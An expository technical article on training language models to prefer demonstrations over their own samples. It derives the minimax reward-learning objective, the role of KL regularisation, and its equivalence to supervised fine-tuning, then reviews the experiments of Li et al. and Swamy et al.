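# Training language models to prefer demonstrations over their own samples, and the role of KL regularisation

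## Background: imitation, rewards and samples from the model

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of an expert's behaviour. For a language model, each example, called a demonstration, is a prompt with a response written by a person or a stronger model. The standard method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability that the model gives to each demonstrated response. In a newer family of methods, the model also writes its own response to the same prompt, and training favours the demonstrated response over the model's own. These methods usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

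The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes methods that copy an expert's actions from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would explain those actions. Training a language model to prefer demonstrations over its own samples draws on both of these older traditions. It infers a reward from the demonstrations, explicitly or implicitly, and produces a model whose responses resemble them.

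### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y with m tokens is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

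The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Because these products become so small, practitioners work with the log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model as a probability distribution over responses.

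Demonstrations are samples from another such distribution, the expert distribution π_E. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over them. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that this is the same as minimising a KL divergence from the expert distribution to the policy. The reason is visible once the divergence is written out, with both averages taken over responses y from the expert:

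KL(π_E ‖ π) = E[log π_E(y | x)] − E[log π(y | x)]

The E[log π_E(y | x)] term does not depend on the policy, so any change to the policy that lowers the SFT loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. At a perfect minimum, the policy would equal the expert distribution. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) derives the same loss both by matching the distribution of each next token along the demonstrations and by matching the distribution of complete responses. SFT requires only samples from the expert, not the value of π_E(y | x) for any response, which is much of its practical appeal.

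### The two orders of the KL divergence

KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and is not symmetric. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The table gives the divergence in both orders for two mismatches between expert and policy, using natural logarithms.

| Expert's probabilities (A, B) | Policy's probabilities (A, B) | KL(π_E ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π_E) |
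|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the upper row, the policy almost never gives response B, which the expert gives half the time. KL(π_E ‖ π) is large because half of the expert's samples are very unlikely under the policy. It would grow without limit as the policy's probability of B went to zero, whereas KL(π ‖ π_E) would never exceed log 2, about 0.69. In the lower row, the policy assigns half its probability to a response that the expert almost never gives, so KL(π ‖ π_E) is larger than KL(π_E ‖ π).

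Minimising KL(π_E ‖ π), as SFT does, pushes a policy to cover everything the expert does, even if it also puts some probability on things the expert would not do. This is called mode-covering (or mass-covering) behaviour. Minimising KL(π ‖ π_E) leads to mode-seeking behaviour, where the policy is pushed to stay within what the expert does, even if it leaves some of that out. The two behaviours differ only when the policy does not fully match the expert distribution, since an exact match minimises both divergences. Sun infers that mass-covering objectives, including SFT, suit closed-ended tasks better.

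Writers often call KL(π_E ‖ π) the forward KL and KL(π ‖ π_E) the reverse KL, but usage is inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for both the SFT divergence and a penalty whose first argument is the policy, so it is safer to rely on the order of the arguments than on the label.

KL(π ‖ π_E) is difficult to compute in practice. Sampling from the policy is easy, but the formula also requires the expert's probability for each sample. A set of demonstrations does not include these probabilities, so they have to be estimated another way.

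### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons as well as demonstrations. Annotators look at two responses to one prompt and choose the better, giving pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A reward model r(x, y) is a trained function that scores a response to a prompt. To fit it to the pairs, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

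P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss is also about seven times steeper when the preferred response trails by 2 than when it leads by 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model still gets wrong. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss.

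The assumption of a single scale can fail. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three annotators each rank three responses consistently, but their pooled votes form a cycle. Two thirds prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. When a pair consists of a demonstration and a response from the model, the label comes from assuming that the demonstration is better, not from a vote. Zeng and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if the expert data are of high quality.

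The RLHF pipeline begins with SFT, then fits a reward model to preference pairs, and then trains the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model this stage starts from, and the KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. The policy comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is largest when the policy produces responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. The problem has an exact solution, the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward, but computing it would require summing over every possible response.

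Practitioners improve the policy by sampling from it. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples a response, scores it, and moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of the response's log-probability, scaled by the score. The score can come from any source, because the method never differentiates it. An SFT step has the same form, with the response taken from the expert and the score fixed at one.

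### Distribution shift

During SFT, the model predicts each token from a prefix the expert wrote, but when it later generates text, it continues from a prefix it wrote itself. If it picks an early token the expert would not have chosen, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data, where its next choice may be worse. This mismatch is called distribution shift, or exposure bias in older work on text generation. SFT does not correct it because the model's own responses never enter the training set.

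Researchers worried about this because mistakes can accumulate faster than the length of the response increases. For example, a policy might go wrong with probability 0.001 at each token. If it always recovers immediately, a 100-token response contains 0.1 bad tokens on average and a 200-token response contains 0.2. If it never recovers, the averages are about 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad tokens. Theoretical bounds for behavioural cloning, the name for SFT's counterpart in robotics and control, also grow with the square of the length.

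This argument is common, but how far it applies to language models is not settled. Zeng and colleagues cite the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer IRL, but they also report a recent analysis, supported by its researchers' own experiments, in which a policy that exactly minimises the SFT loss keeps its guarantees over long horizons. Neural networks cannot reach that exact minimum in practice, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error matters. Text generation is also easier than the settings the theory usually covers, because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result. Distribution shift is a real gap in what SFT trains on, but the claim that it causes large losses in practice needs separate evidence.

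The obvious remedy is on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy. A robot has to act in the world or in a simulator to collect such data, but a language model needs only a prompt and computing time because, as Sun observes, each state is known to follow from the previous one by appending a token. On-policy responses don't come with a judgement of their quality. RLHF gets this judgement from a reward model fitted to human choices, while training a model to prefer demonstrations treats the policy's own response as worse than the demonstration.

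### Where the contrast comes from

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) fits a reward by subtracting the model's behaviour from the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recover the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. They therefore chose the distribution over routes with the highest entropy among those that match the drivers' average use of each road feature. This makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The gradient for fitting the reward is then the drivers' feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the model's routes contain more motorway miles than the drivers' routes, the reward for motorway miles goes down. Learning stops when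 the counts match. Ziebart and colleagues calculated the expected counts by dynamic programming, using features they had chosen by hand.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) replaced the hand-chosen features with a second network and the calculation with samples. A discriminator learns to tell real data from a generator's output, while the generator learns to make the two indistinguishable. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the densities of the data and the generator. The game reaches its optimum only when these densities are equal. The generator's samples serve as negatives, so the negatives change as the generator improves. The paper contrasts this with noise-contrastive estimation, an earlier method that draws negatives from a fixed noise distribution, where learning slows dramatically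 once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. The best discriminator also gives the ratio of the two densities, which Sun uses to estimate the missing expert term in KL(π ‖ π_E).

Generative adversarial networks did not carry over directly to text, because the generator learns from small changes to its output and a token cannot be changed slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treated the generator as a policy and trained it with a policy gradient, using the discriminator's score for a finished sequence as the reward. To value an unfinished sequence, it sampled several completions and averaged their scores. The generator was first trained by maximum likelihood. Training then alternated between updating the generator and retraining the discriminator on real sequences and an equal number of new samples from the current generator. This procedure has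 most of the components of later methods for language models, but not the KL penalty.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) connected IRL to adversarial training. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then optimising it amounts to matching the expert's distribution over states and actions, and that a suitable restriction on the reward turns the matching criterion into the one used by generative adversarial networks. The discriminator then serves as a learned cost function for the policy. On a simulated humanoid, their method equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. On another task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method required many samples from the policy, about as many as training the experts by reinforcement learning had. Ho and Ermon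 also limited the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update, which protected training from noisy gradients. Because this limit was measured from the most recent policy, it did not keep the final policy close to any fixed reference.

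## The minimax objective and how it is derived

A demonstration dataset contains one response per prompt, so there is no pair of responses for the Bradley–Terry loss to compare. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining a good reward as one whose optimal policy, under a KL penalty, gives the demonstrations high probability. A few lines of algebra turn this definition into a comparison between the demonstrations and the policy's own samples.

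### The two-level problem

Let r be a reward with trainable parameters θ, and let π_r be the policy that is optimal for r. The problem has an upper level, which chooses the reward, and a lower level, which fixes the policy that goes with it:

Upper level: choose r to maximise E[log π_r(y | x)], with y sampled from π_E

Lower level: π_r is the policy π that maximises E[r(x, y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y′ sampled from π

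The upper level has the same form as SFT, except that the policy can change only through the reward. The lower level is the last stage of RLHF. Problems with this nested structure, called bilevel problems, usually take a lot of computation, because every change to the upper level changes the solution of the lower one, and tracking that change generally requires second derivatives. Li and colleagues avoid this computation because their lower level has an exact solution.

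The formulation comes from control. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) sets up the same two levels for simulated robots, with an entropy bonus where Li and colleagues have the KL penalty. If the reference policy is uniform, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is a constant minus the entropy of π, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. A uniform reference makes little sense for text because it would emit random tokens. With a pretrained or SFT model as the reference, the penalty pulls the policy towards fluent text.

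### The policy that is optimal for a given reward

Consider a single prompt, and leave x out of the notation. Define a number Z and a policy π_r by

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The sum runs over every possible response, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this π_r really is the solution of the lower level, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

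r(y) = β log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Now put this expression for r into the lower-level objective of an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

E[r(y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

Z does not depend on π, so the right-hand side is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens at π = π_r. Its maximum value is β log Z.

In the closed form, the odds of response a against response b are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). At β = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, a reward 0.2 higher multiplies a response's odds by about 7.4. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, and a response with zero probability under that policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

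### From the likelihood to the minimax objective

With the closed form in hand, the upper level no longer needs the lower one as a constraint. The log-probability of a demonstration y is

log π_r(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The reference term is a constant, and the reward term takes one evaluation of the reward model. The difficulty is log Z, the log-normaliser, because nobody can sum over all possible responses. The calculation above offers a way out. It showed that β log Z is the maximum of the lower-level objective, so, after dividing by β,

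log Z = max over π of { E[r(y′)]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

An impossible sum has become an optimisation over policies, which reinforcement learning can attempt from samples. The log-normaliser enters the likelihood with a minus sign, and minus a maximum is the minimum of the negated expression. Averaging over prompts and dropping the constant reference term gives Lemma 3.1 of Li and colleagues:

max over r, min over π of E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

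with y sampled from the expert and y′ from the policy π.

The KL term is added here, whereas RLHF subtracts it, because the policy minimises this expression. This is equivalent to maximising the reward of the policy's own samples minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The KL term does not depend on the reward, so for a fixed policy, training the reward only widens the gap in reward between demonstrations and samples.

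The derivation also explains why the policy's samples serve as negatives even though no one has labelled them as bad. Probabilities add up to one, so a demonstration can gain probability only if other responses lose it, and the samples stand in for those other responses. Lemma 3.1 assumes that the minimum over policies is exact, but a real policy only approximates it. For any policy π, the same algebra shows that the expression inside the minimax (with the reference term put back) equals the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus an error of KL(π ‖ π_r). A badly trained policy therefore makes the objective too high, and a reward that raises the objective need not make the demonstrations more likely.

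### The gradient for the reward

Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters gives

∇ℓ = (1/β) { E[∇r(x, y)] − E[∇r(x, y′)] }, with y from π_E and y′ from π_r

The demonstration half of the gradient raises the reward of the expert's responses. The sample half, which comes from differentiating log Z, lowers the reward of the policy's responses, and lowers it most for those the policy gives most often. If each response's reward could be adjusted independently, the gradient for response y would be (π_E(y) − π_r(y))/β. For a response that the expert gives 30% of the time and the policy 10% of the time, the gradient would be 0.2/β, so its reward would rise. The gradient would reach zero once the two frequencies were equal. This is the feature-count rule of Ziebart and colleagues with a general reward in place of a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

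The policy shifts when the reward changes, but the gradient has no term for this shift because, at the minimum over policies, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the objective. The second derivatives that make bilevel problems computationally demanding therefore drop out.

Li and colleagues then rewrite the gradient without a reward model. The earlier formula for r(y) expresses the reward as β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)), the log-ratio reward, plus β log Z. That last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when the reward of a sample is subtracted from the reward of a demonstration for the same prompt. With the policy π_θ written in terms of its parameters, what remains is their Lemma 3.2:

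∇ℓ = E[ ∇ log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − ∇ log(π_θ(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) ]

The β in the log-ratio cancels the 1/β in front. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) keep the 1/β in their conference slides of the same title and in some lines of the paper's appendix, but a constant factor only rescales the step size. Lemma 3.2 allows a single language model to serve as both policy and reward. When y′ is a fresh sample, the subtracted term averages to zero and the expected gradient equals that of SFT, so any advantage over SFT must have another source.

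### The alternating algorithm

Lemma 3.1 suggests a simple training loop, which Li and colleagues call Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT). Each round has three steps:

1. Draw prompts with their demonstrations, and sample one response to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Take K gradient steps on the reward, each of which raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's response to the same prompt.
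3. Update the policy to the optimum for the new reward.

The loop runs for T rounds. For a language model, the third step cannot be carried out exactly in practice because the closed form contains Z. Li and colleagues replace it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Their second algorithm, Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT), keeps the two loops but uses the gradient from Lemma 3.2, so a single update changes both the reward and the policy.

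Sampling is slow, so both algorithms sample once per round and reuse the responses for all K steps. After the first step, the responses come from a policy that no longer matches the current reward, which biases the gradient estimate. The algorithm in the 2022 paper by Zeng and colleagues addresses a similar mismatch by taking one policy step per reward step and changing the reward more slowly than the policy. This keeps the policy close to the optimum for the current reward without solving the lower level completely.

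### An example with three responses

Li and colleagues illustrate the two-level problem with one prompt and three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, the only demonstration is y₃, and the reward has to lie between 0 and R. The likelihood of y₃ rises with its own reward and falls with the rewards of the other two. The best reward is therefore R for y₃ and 0 for y₁ and y₂, and the closed form gives

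π_r(y₃) = e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)), and π_r(y₁) = π_r(y₂) = 1 / (2 + e^(R/β))

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-level problem, R/β = 2 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 |

The published table has 2 in the numerator for both y₁ and y₂. This gives each one the combined probability of the pair, so the row would add up to more than one.

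The numbers also agree with Lemma 3.1. At the solution, the difference between the demonstration's reward and the policy's average reward, divided by β, is 0.426, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.433. These two values sum to 0.859, which is log(0.787/0.333), the gain in the demonstration's log-probability over the reference policy.

The alternating algorithm reaches this solution gradually. Suppose β = 1, R = 2 and the step size is 0.5, with all rewards starting at zero and updates averaged over many samples. In the first round, the policy produces y₃ a third of the time, so the reward of y₃ goes up by 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33. The rewards of y₁ and y₂ would go down, but they are already at their lower limit. The policy's probability of y₃ rises to 0.41 after one round and 0.48 after two. The steps shrink as the policy produces y₃ more often, and the reward of y₃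 reaches its upper limit in the tenth round.

Li and colleagues see the remaining probability on y₁ and y₂ as an advantage when the starting model is strong, since SFT would discard what that model has already learned about them. The example does show this, but only because R limits the reward. At the solution, the gradient on the reward of y₃ is still 0.213/β, so without the limit the reward would keep growing and the policy would approach the SFT solution. y₁ and y₂ also keep equal shares of the remaining probability even if one is a good answer and the other is nonsense.

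### What the convergence theorem guarantees

For both algorithms, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient of the log-likelihood. With a step size proportional to 1/√(TK), the smallest expected squared gradient over the whole run is at most of order

1/√(TK) + 1/T

As the number of rounds grows, at least one set of parameters produced during training comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point could be the best reward, only a local optimum, or a saddle point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show what the policy converges to.

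The theorem's conditions differ considerably from those under which language models are trained. For RFT, the proof assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, which PPO does not do. It also requires the policy's probabilities to stay above some fixed positive minimum, and the constants in the bound grow as that minimum shrinks. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible 100-token responses, so the least likely of them has probability at most about 10^−450. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement but no usable estimate of how many steps are enough.

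Li and colleagues also take the theorem as support for sampling rarely, with few rounds (T) and many reward steps in each (K). If the bound holds as printed, it only partly supports this, because the 1/T term does not shrink as K grows. With 5 rounds of 1,000 steps, 1/√(TK) is 0.014 and 1/T is 0.2. Their RFT experiments used a single round, so 1/T is 1. One step of the proof also seems to use too small a bound. It bounds the squared length of a sum of k gradients, each no longer than G, by a multiple of kG², but their lengths alone guarantee only k²G². With k²G², the same argument gives K/T instead of 1/T, so more steps on stale samples make the bound worse. The bound would still imply convergence as T grows with K fixed, but it would give no reason to prefer a large K.

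Stronger results exist for simpler rewards. The log-normaliser is a convex function of the rewards, so the log-likelihood is concave in them. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the log-likelihood is also concave in the weights, and every stationary point is a global optimum. The 2022 paper by Zeng and colleagues proves this for the entropy version by showing that the problem is the dual of maximum-entropy IRL. The argument fails for a neural network reward, because the network's output is not linear in its parameters. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) claims global optimality for neural rewards when the networks have far more parameters than they need. Its bound on the number of steps grows as ε^−8, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. The result is for an algorithm that updates its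 policy by soft Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, and it does not automatically apply to RFT or IRFT.

### Finite data and the log-sigmoid loss

The derivation so far samples demonstrations from the expert distribution, but in practice there is only a fixed dataset D. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues therefore write the objective as

max over r, min over π of E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ], with (x, y) drawn from D and y′ from π

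This is Lemma 3.1 multiplied by β, with the dataset in place of the expert, and the multiplication does not change the solution. How much the substitution matters depends on the size of the dataset. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and C_r and that the reference policy's log-probabilities never fall below C_p. They show that, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the log-likelihood and its finite-data version differ by at most

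(C_r − C_p) √( ln(2/δ) / (2|D|) )

For 50,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.006. The factor in front can be large because C_p has to cover even the least likely response. If that response has a log-probability of −1,000, the bound is about 6, which corresponds to a factor of about 400 in probability. The bound also applies only to a reward chosen in advance. A reward fitted to the same demonstrations can score better on them than on new ones, so the result does not rule out overfitting.

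The tutorial's version of the alternating algorithm fits the reward fully against the current policy before updating the policy. This fails with the objective as written, because the objective has no upper bound when the policy is fixed. Once the reward model scores demonstrations higher than samples on average, doubling all its scores doubles the objective, and this can be repeated indefinitely. In the full minimax problem, the policy changes with each new reward, which keeps the objective finite, but the alternating scheme doesn't update the policy until the reward step is over. The tutorial therefore replaces the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′) in the reward step with log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), which can never exceed zero. The reward step then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's sample as the rejected one. Unlike the linear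 version, which weights every pair equally, this loss gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model still gets wrong.

Li and colleagues make the same substitution when they train with IRFT, to keep log-probabilities from growing excessively. Their convergence theorem covers the linear gradient of Lemma 3.2, so it does not apply to the loss they use in training.

The substitution also changes the solution. Suppose there are two responses, which the expert gives with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the reward can take any value. Under the linear objective, the policy settles at the expert's probabilities. With the log-sigmoid, the best reward against a policy π is log(π_E/π) plus a constant. If the policy matched the expert, both responses would therefore have the same reward, and the KL penalty would move the policy back towards the reference.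 The policy settles at 0.75 and 0.25, where the reward for the expert's more likely response is higher by log 3. A smaller β brings the policy closer to the expert, but with a fixed reference policy and a positive β, the policy does not match the expert exactly.

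## What the contrast adds to supervised fine-tuning

The minimax objective is derived from the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which SFT also maximises. Sceptics therefore ask whether training against the policy's own samples achieves anything that SFT doesn't achieve with less compute. Under idealised conditions, it adds nothing to SFT. Practical algorithms depart from those conditions in several ways, and researchers disagree about whether any of these departures help.

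### Why the solutions coincide

Suppose the reward can take any value for each response, and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Take any other distribution p that is positive everywhere, and set

r(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y))

The closed form for the optimal policy multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β). With this reward the factor is p(y)/π_ref(y), so the optimal policy is p. Every such distribution is therefore optimal for some reward. Looking for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely is then the same as looking for the distribution that makes them most likely, which is SFT with no limit on the policy. Both searches lead to the expert distribution or, with a fixed dataset, to the observed frequencies. (A response that never appears in the data would need an infinitely low reward, so the policy can only approach that solution.)

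If the reward is unrestricted, the value of β does not affect the fitted policy. Suppose the expert gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy is uniform. The fitted rewards then differ by β log 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1, and the policy is 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases. The KL penalty restrains the policy for a given reward, but here the fitted reward grows in proportion to β and offsets the penalty.

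A real network cannot represent every distribution, but the argument still holds if the reward is the log-ratio reward of that same network. The optimal policies are then exactly the policies the network can represent, so the search over rewards is SFT with that network. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove the counterpart for preference data in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. If the reward models and the policies cover the same set of functions and optimisation is exact, fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly.

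### Why the gradients coincide

IRFT, the version of the alternating algorithm without a reward model, takes gradient steps on the policy and may never reach the optimum. The sceptical argument covers these steps too. Let the parameters θ belong to the policy itself, and average the gradient of the log-probability over the policy's own samples:

Σ π_θ(y′ | x) ∇ log π_θ(y′ | x) = Σ ∇π_θ(y′ | x) = ∇ Σ π_θ(y′ | x) = ∇1 = 0

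The first equality holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. The reference policy has no gradient, so the sample term in Lemma 3.2 averages to zero, leaving only the SFT gradient. Swamy and colleagues state this as a theorem about a linear version of Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), a method that contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses using log-ratio rewards. They note that the sample term is a REINFORCE step in which every response has a reward of one, so the expected update is zero. The result requires no assumption about what the network can represent.

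The sample term still adds noise. In the two-response example, suppose the policy is uniform and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first response. The SFT gradient from one demonstration has mean 0.4 and variance 0.09. Subtracting the gradient of one sample leaves the mean at 0.4 but raises the variance to 0.34. With fresh samples and a linear loss, the contrast therefore requires extra computation and makes each step less accurate.

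### What breaks the equivalence

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they parameterise the language model directly in their IRFT experiments, which turns Lemma 3.2 into the gradient of a supervised problem. With fresh samples and a linear loss, they would have been running noisy SFT, but they used a log-sigmoid loss and reused their samples, and both choices change the result. Using a reward that is less flexible than the policy would also change it.

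Suppose a response can be correct or wrong and formal or informal, and the reference policy gives the four combinations equal probability. All ten demonstrations are formal, and eight are correct. Unrestricted SFT gives formal correct responses a probability of 0.8 and formal wrong ones 0.2. If the reward can depend only on correctness, the two-level problem gives 0.4 to each kind of correct response and 0.1 to each kind of wrong one. The restricted reward has generalised from formal responses to informal ones, which is useful if tone doesn't matter and harmful if the expert was formal on purpose. SFT restricted to policies that are optimal for such rewards would produce the same policy, so the generalisation comes from the restriction, and the samples are only a means of imposing it.

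Using a separate reward network also splits the two approximations that SFT makes at once into separate steps. Training first fits the reward by maximum likelihood, then fits the policy by minimising KL(π ‖ π_r). The second step is mode-seeking, whereas SFT is mode-covering, and this difference matters if the policy network cannot represent π_r.

Stale negatives have a different effect. If the samples come from an older policy π_old, the zero-mean identity no longer applies, and the linear objective becomes, up to a constant,

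KL(π_old ‖ π) − KL(π_E ‖ π)

Maximising this objective moves the policy towards the expert and away from its own earlier samples. It has no natural stopping point, because in the two-response example with uniform π_old, the gradient on the log-odds is 0.4 whatever the current policy is. SFT stops when the first response reaches a probability of 0.9, but training against stale negatives continues towards 1. The identity also fails when sampling at a low temperature, which favours the more likely tokens, because the samples no longer follow π.

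For the log-sigmoid loss, write h(y) for log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The loss on a pair is −log σ(β(h(y) − h(y′))), and the step that lowers it is

β σ(−β(h(y) − h(y′))) · [∇ log π_θ(y | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y′ | x)]

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, where h is zero for every response and the factor σ(0) is 1/2 for every pair. The constant β/2 comes out of the average, the sample term vanishes by the zero-mean identity, and the expected first step is β/2 times the SFT gradient. At β = 0.1 that is a twentieth of an SFT step in the same direction. (The loss that Li and colleagues print leaves out β, which makes the factor 1/2.)

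From the second step on, the factor differs from pair to pair. It is largest for pairs where training has raised the sample's probability more than the demonstration's, relative to the reference. Because the factor depends on y′, the sample term no longer averages to zero. Expanding the factor for small β gives, among other terms, −β²/4 times the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), so fresh samples now pull the policy back towards the reference.

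In the two-response example, the expert gives one response 90% of the time. The table shows the model's probability of giving that response once training with each combination has converged. The reference policy is uniform, and all the stale negatives are sampled from it.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, or linear loss with fresh negatives | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Log-sigmoid loss with fresh negatives | 0.88 | 0.75 |
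| Linear loss with stale negatives | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid loss with stale negatives | above 0.999999999 | 0.90 |

With the log-sigmoid loss and a small β, stale negatives push the policy far past the expert, to odds of 9¹⁰ to one. No combination does better than SFT here, because SFT already matches the expert exactly when the data are unlimited and the policy can take any value. Any advantage over SFT must come from limited data, an imperfect network or incomplete training.

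Training is nearly always incomplete. Li and colleagues, for instance, train for two epochs after each round of sampling. But SFT can stop early too, so incomplete training alone doesn't separate the methods. If each response had its own adjustable reward, reward learning would take the policy along the same path as SFT on the response logits, at a different speed. The paths can differ when a network generalises from one response to others, because a network that scores whole responses may generalise differently from one that predicts tokens.

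### Why reinforcement learning helps in practice

Swamy and colleagues combine these equivalences with an argument from information theory. By the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. A reward model is computed from the data, and the policy's samples are computed from a model and random numbers, so neither contains new information about what people prefer. This limits what any method can learn in principle, but one training procedure could still extract more of the available information than another. Swamy and colleagues ran experiments to look for the reason.

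One experiment compared offline and online versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to log-ratio rewards. The models were Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise forum posts using about 93,000 human preference pairs. The offline version trained on these pairs directly. The online version fitted a separate reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO with the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the new pairs. Both versions used the same hyperparameters and starting checkpoint. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test prompts, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size tried, although the equivalence theorems imply that there should be no gap.

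Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations from the literature. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, although it should have helped if redundant samples simply made optimisation easier. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy when all the training pairs came from the SFT policy, although the advantage should shrink on such a narrow dataset if it came from reward models making better use of varied data. Weaker regularisation in offline DPO may contribute, but both versions used the same regulariser in the main experiment. Reward models that gave one score to a whole response predicted held-out preferences better than ones built from token log-probabilities, and were also better at picking the best of several samples. Swamy and colleagues regard this as a restatement of the puzzle, since both kinds of model started from the same checkpoint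 and used the same data.

Their preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary takes a simpler function than writing one. The reward model and the policy are equally large, but training tends to find simple functions from less data, so the reward model learns its task well. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy chose among samples about as well as those of the same size, and larger ones brought no visible gain.

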